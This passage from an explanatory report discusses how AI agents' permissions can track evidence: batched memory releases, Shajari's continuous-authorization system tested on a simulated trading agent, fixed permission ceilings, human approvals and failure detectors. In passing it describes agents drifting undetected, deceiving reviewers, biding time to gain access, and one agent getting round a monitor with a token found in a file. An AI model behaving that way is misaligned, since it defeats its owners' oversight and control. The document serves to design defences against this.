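Treating the agent as a new version every time it saves a note would be impractical. If an agent does ten tasks a day and saves notes each evening, no version ever has more than ten tasks on record. Ten tasks without a failure are only enough evidence that the failure rate is below about 26%, so the agent would never qualify for promotion.

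Zhang and Zhang propose considering whether a change can influence a protected action. A saved note that becomes a standing instruction clearly can. But the assistant's notes on diabetes treatment were ordinary facts and still led to a privacy violation, so an owner can't safely exempt facts.

A better compromise is to release memory in batches. The agent saves new notes separately and keeps working from the last approved copy. Once a week, software runs a fixed set of test tasks with the new notes, and the owner releases them if the results are still good. The agent then has one new version a week instead of one a day. However, it can't use a lesson until the following week, and the tests can miss a harm that nobody thought to test for.

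Deleting a batch that turns out to be harmful may not undo the damage. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that search indexes, learned skills and other files can still reflect material after someone removes the original. The owner should therefore retest the agent before restoring its tier.

### Permissions that follow the evidence

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, a November 2026 proposal by Mehdi Shajari, combines version binding with expiring evidence. The system records the evidence for each permission and counts that evidence only while it is valid and applies to present conditions. When something relevant changes, the system recalculates the agent's permissions within limits the owner has set.

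In the main test, a simulated trading agent may place live orders of up to $10,000 on its own because its evaluations cover a normal market. The market then enters a state that the evaluations did not cover, so they no longer apply, although they are still valid. The system lowers the limit to $1,000 and lets the agent propose orders but not place them. When the market returns to normal, the agent gets its earlier permissions back.

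The system also reduced the agent's permissions when Shajari replaced its model, but didn't change them when he changed only the colour theme of a dashboard. It gives each set of permissions a version number and checks that number before an action takes effect. In another test, an order had been approved under the old permissions, and the system refused it before it reached the simulated broker. This check stops a queued action from running after its approval is out of date, at least where a gateway controls the last step.

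Shajari's 48 scenario tests cover only this trading setting, and he designed both the system and the tests. He told the system about each change, so the results show that it responds correctly to reported changes, but not how often it would miss a change or restrict a sound agent. He didn't test agents that learn as they work, or behaviour that worsens without any change to the system. If nobody observes the drift, the agent keeps its old permissions.

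How much an agent should be allowed to do depends on how much risk its owner accepts, as well as on the evidence. In the tests, the system applied two owners' policies to the same facts. It ended live trading under the cautious policy and kept it, with a $5,000 limit, under the more tolerant one.

### Permissions no record can earn

The repairs described so far work only if someone notices a change. To protect against undetected drift, an owner can use the ceiling to set some actions that an agent can't earn, however good its record is.

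Zhang and Zhang set out why this works. Let B be the fixed limit on what an agent may do, and let P′ be the permissions that its record seems to justify. The agent receives

P = P′ ∩ B

A good record can enlarge P′ but does not affect B. If deleting the production database is outside B, it is also outside P, whether the agent is sound, has drifted or has deceived every reviewer. Zhang and Zhang conclude that a system may reward performance "only if it also fixes a bound that no performance can move".

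Undetected drift could make T very long in the earlier bound on harm, r × T × L. Ruling out the most damaging actions lowers L without requiring an estimate of T. It also gives an agent like the enemy in Sobel's model less reason to wait, because good behaviour can never earn it access to those actions.

Zhang and Zhang's proof of this protection requires that every protected action pass through a monitor outside the agent's control, that the monitor know the action's full effects, and that no agent can delegate more authority than it has. The agent at PocketOS got round the first condition when it found a token in a file.

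Owners also have to decide which actions to rule out. It makes more sense to rule out those whose worst result they could not accept than to rule out everything irreversible. Tomašev and colleagues count sending an external email as irreversible, along with executing a trade and deleting a database, so an agent barred from all irreversible actions could hardly answer a customer. Where possible, it also makes sense to make the remaining actions reversible, as Railway did by delaying deletions for 48 hours.

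If an action is occasionally necessary, a person can approve each use. Approval is weaker than a ban, since most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. It works best if such requests are rare and look different from routine ones. Neither a ban nor approval stops an agent from misusing the permissions it still has.

### What the repairs cost

False demotions are rare for one agent but add up across a company. Suppose a company has 200 agents like the programmer's, and people review five tasks a week from each. With the window of 100 tasks, the company wrongly demotes a sound agent about once every three weeks. Under the promotion rule in the earlier example, someone then has to approve 150 replies before that agent can regain its tier, which takes five hours at two minutes each.

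A rise in corrections may also have nothing to do with the agent. Weber and Taneja distinguish cases where the agent has got worse from those where the professional's methods or the scoring criteria have changed. If the programmer starts to prefer shorter replies, she will correct more of them, and the right response is to update the instructions. An outsider can also cause demotions deliberately. Shajari warns that an attacker could produce signs of misbehaviour to interrupt an agent's work.

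Software that flags suspicious runs could save review time, but when failures are rare, most of its flags would be wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a detector set to flag 10% of good runs. In one test set, nearly all the flags were correct because 87% of the runs were failures. With the same setting, if an agent failed only 0.5% of the time, even a detector that caught every failure would raise about 20 false flags for each real one. A flag is therefore a good reason for a person to review the run, but it is too unreliable to justify demoting the agent automatically.

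Interrupted work puts pressure on owners to loosen the rules. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends that tests count the legitimate work a system delays or rejects, as well as the unauthorised actions it allows. Without that count, a company may not learn how much legitimate work its controls disrupt until staff start switching them off.

Some ways of loosening the rules do much less harm than others. In the worked example, raising the CUSUM threshold from 4.6 to 6.9 makes false demotions nearly nine times rarer but delays a justified one by about 30 reviewed tasks. Cutting random review from one task in ten to one in fifty saves the programmer 8 minutes a week but makes every delay five times as long. Letting the agent delete production data after a year of good performance would save her an occasional approval but remove the one protection that doesn't depend on anyone noticing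 that the agent has changed.
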